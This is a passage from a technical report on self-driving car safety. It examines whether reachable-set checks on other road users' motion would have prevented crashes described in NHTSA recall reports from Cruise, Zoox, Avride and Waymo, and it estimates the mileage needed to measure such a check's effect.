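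In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), Cruise notes that this happened once in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind, and that the police mostly blamed the other driver. Cruise stopped making such turns until it released an update with better prediction. It determined that the new software would have chosen a path that avoided the collision.

The predictor seems to have gone wrong by relying on traffic rules, and a reachable set that relied on them would have gone wrong too. If the set assumes that drivers obey lane markings, it includes only right turns for a vehicle in a right-turn lane. This driver was already well over the speed that Koschi and Althoff allow, but their method would have loosened only the speed assumption. It would have kept the lane assumption until the vehicle swerved out of the lane.

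A worst-case set would have included both the right turn and the straight path. But by the time the Cruise car was halfway across, stopping left it in one path and continuing took it into the other. The set could have helped only before the turn, by making the car wait. A vehicle at 40 mph covers 54 metres in three seconds, so the car would have needed a gap of at least 54 metres for a three-second crossing. Drivers regularly turn through smaller gaps, assuming that oncoming traffic will keep to its lane.

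### Injuries after unnecessary braking

Zoox's record on the road provides some evidence of the harm that braking for a false alarm can cause, which the simulations did not measure. In *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the regulator NHTSA analysed the times Zoox's software had braked hard and concluded that its vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a motorcyclist or cyclist, and three caused an injury.

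Zoox's chronology of the recall, published by NHTSA (2025), describes two of these collisions, both in April 2024. In Las Vegas, a test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside, and a motorcyclist accelerating to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" as a motorcyclist came up quickly between lanes. The vehicle braked, and the motorcyclist hit it from behind. Zoox updated its software and reported no further cases. It told the regulator that neither fault posed an unreasonable risk, because such situations were rare and the collisions minor.

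Neither document mentions reachable sets, but a check with very wide sets would produce the same kind of braking. The bus, pickup and driveway crashes, which came from wrong forecasts, injured nobody. A false alarm can injure someone, as Zoox's hard braking did, but there are too few cases to compare that risk with the risk of a wrong forecast, and nobody knows how many crashes that braking prevented.

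### What operators report about their checks

None of these recall accounts mentions a reachable set. Volvo's City Safety did use one, but only for the car it was installed in, and guarding against failed predictions of other road users' motion requires a different check.

The closest recent example is a recall by Avride, which tests self-driving cars with a human operator on board. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride reports that its software could change lanes "with high confidence" without leaving enough room for a vehicle in the next lane. Avride does not attribute the problem to prediction. Between January and March 2026, it released updates that restrict sideways manoeuvres and block a lane change when the software identifies a possible conflict. The block is a separate check on the plan, but Avride does not explain how the software identifies conflicts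 or give crash rates from before and after the updates.

Wider sets around road users would not address the dangers behind other 2026 recalls. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that a car had met an impassable flooded road, and in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox reported that its software might not detect heavy smoke. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes two more Waymo recalls in November, which dealt with closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control.

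A company's claim that an update has fixed a problem also needs checking on the road. That same month, the regulator opened a query into an earlier Waymo recall over school buses, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

None of these companies' accounts compares crash rates with and without a reachability check. A fleet's overall crash rate can't replace that comparison, because it reflects the whole system, including the sensors, maps, planner and choice of routes. This limitation applies to Waymo's 2024 report that its cars had significantly fewer police-reported and injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. Comparing successive software releases is little better, because a release usually changes several components at once. Cruise's July 2022 update, for example, improved prediction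 "among other things".

The effect of one check would also be hard to see among other crashes. Suppose a fleet has two crashes per million miles, and one in 20 of them is caused by prediction failures. If a reachability check prevented half of those, the rate would fall from 2 to 1.95. Detecting that difference with 80 per cent probability would take about 12 billion miles with the check and as many without it. By February 2024, Waymo's cars had travelled a little over 10 million miles without a driver.

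Counting only the crashes due to prediction would reduce the requirement to about 470 million miles each way, but public crash reports seldom contain enough information to identify them. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's account of a collision in Austin in February 2026. A car waiting in a left-turn queue pulled out into the Waymo car's lane, and the two touched as the Waymo car steered away. A worst-case set would have included that move, and the same move by every other car in the queue. The report gives each vehicle's manoeuvre and the Waymo car's speed, 32 mph, but not what the software predicted the other driver would do.
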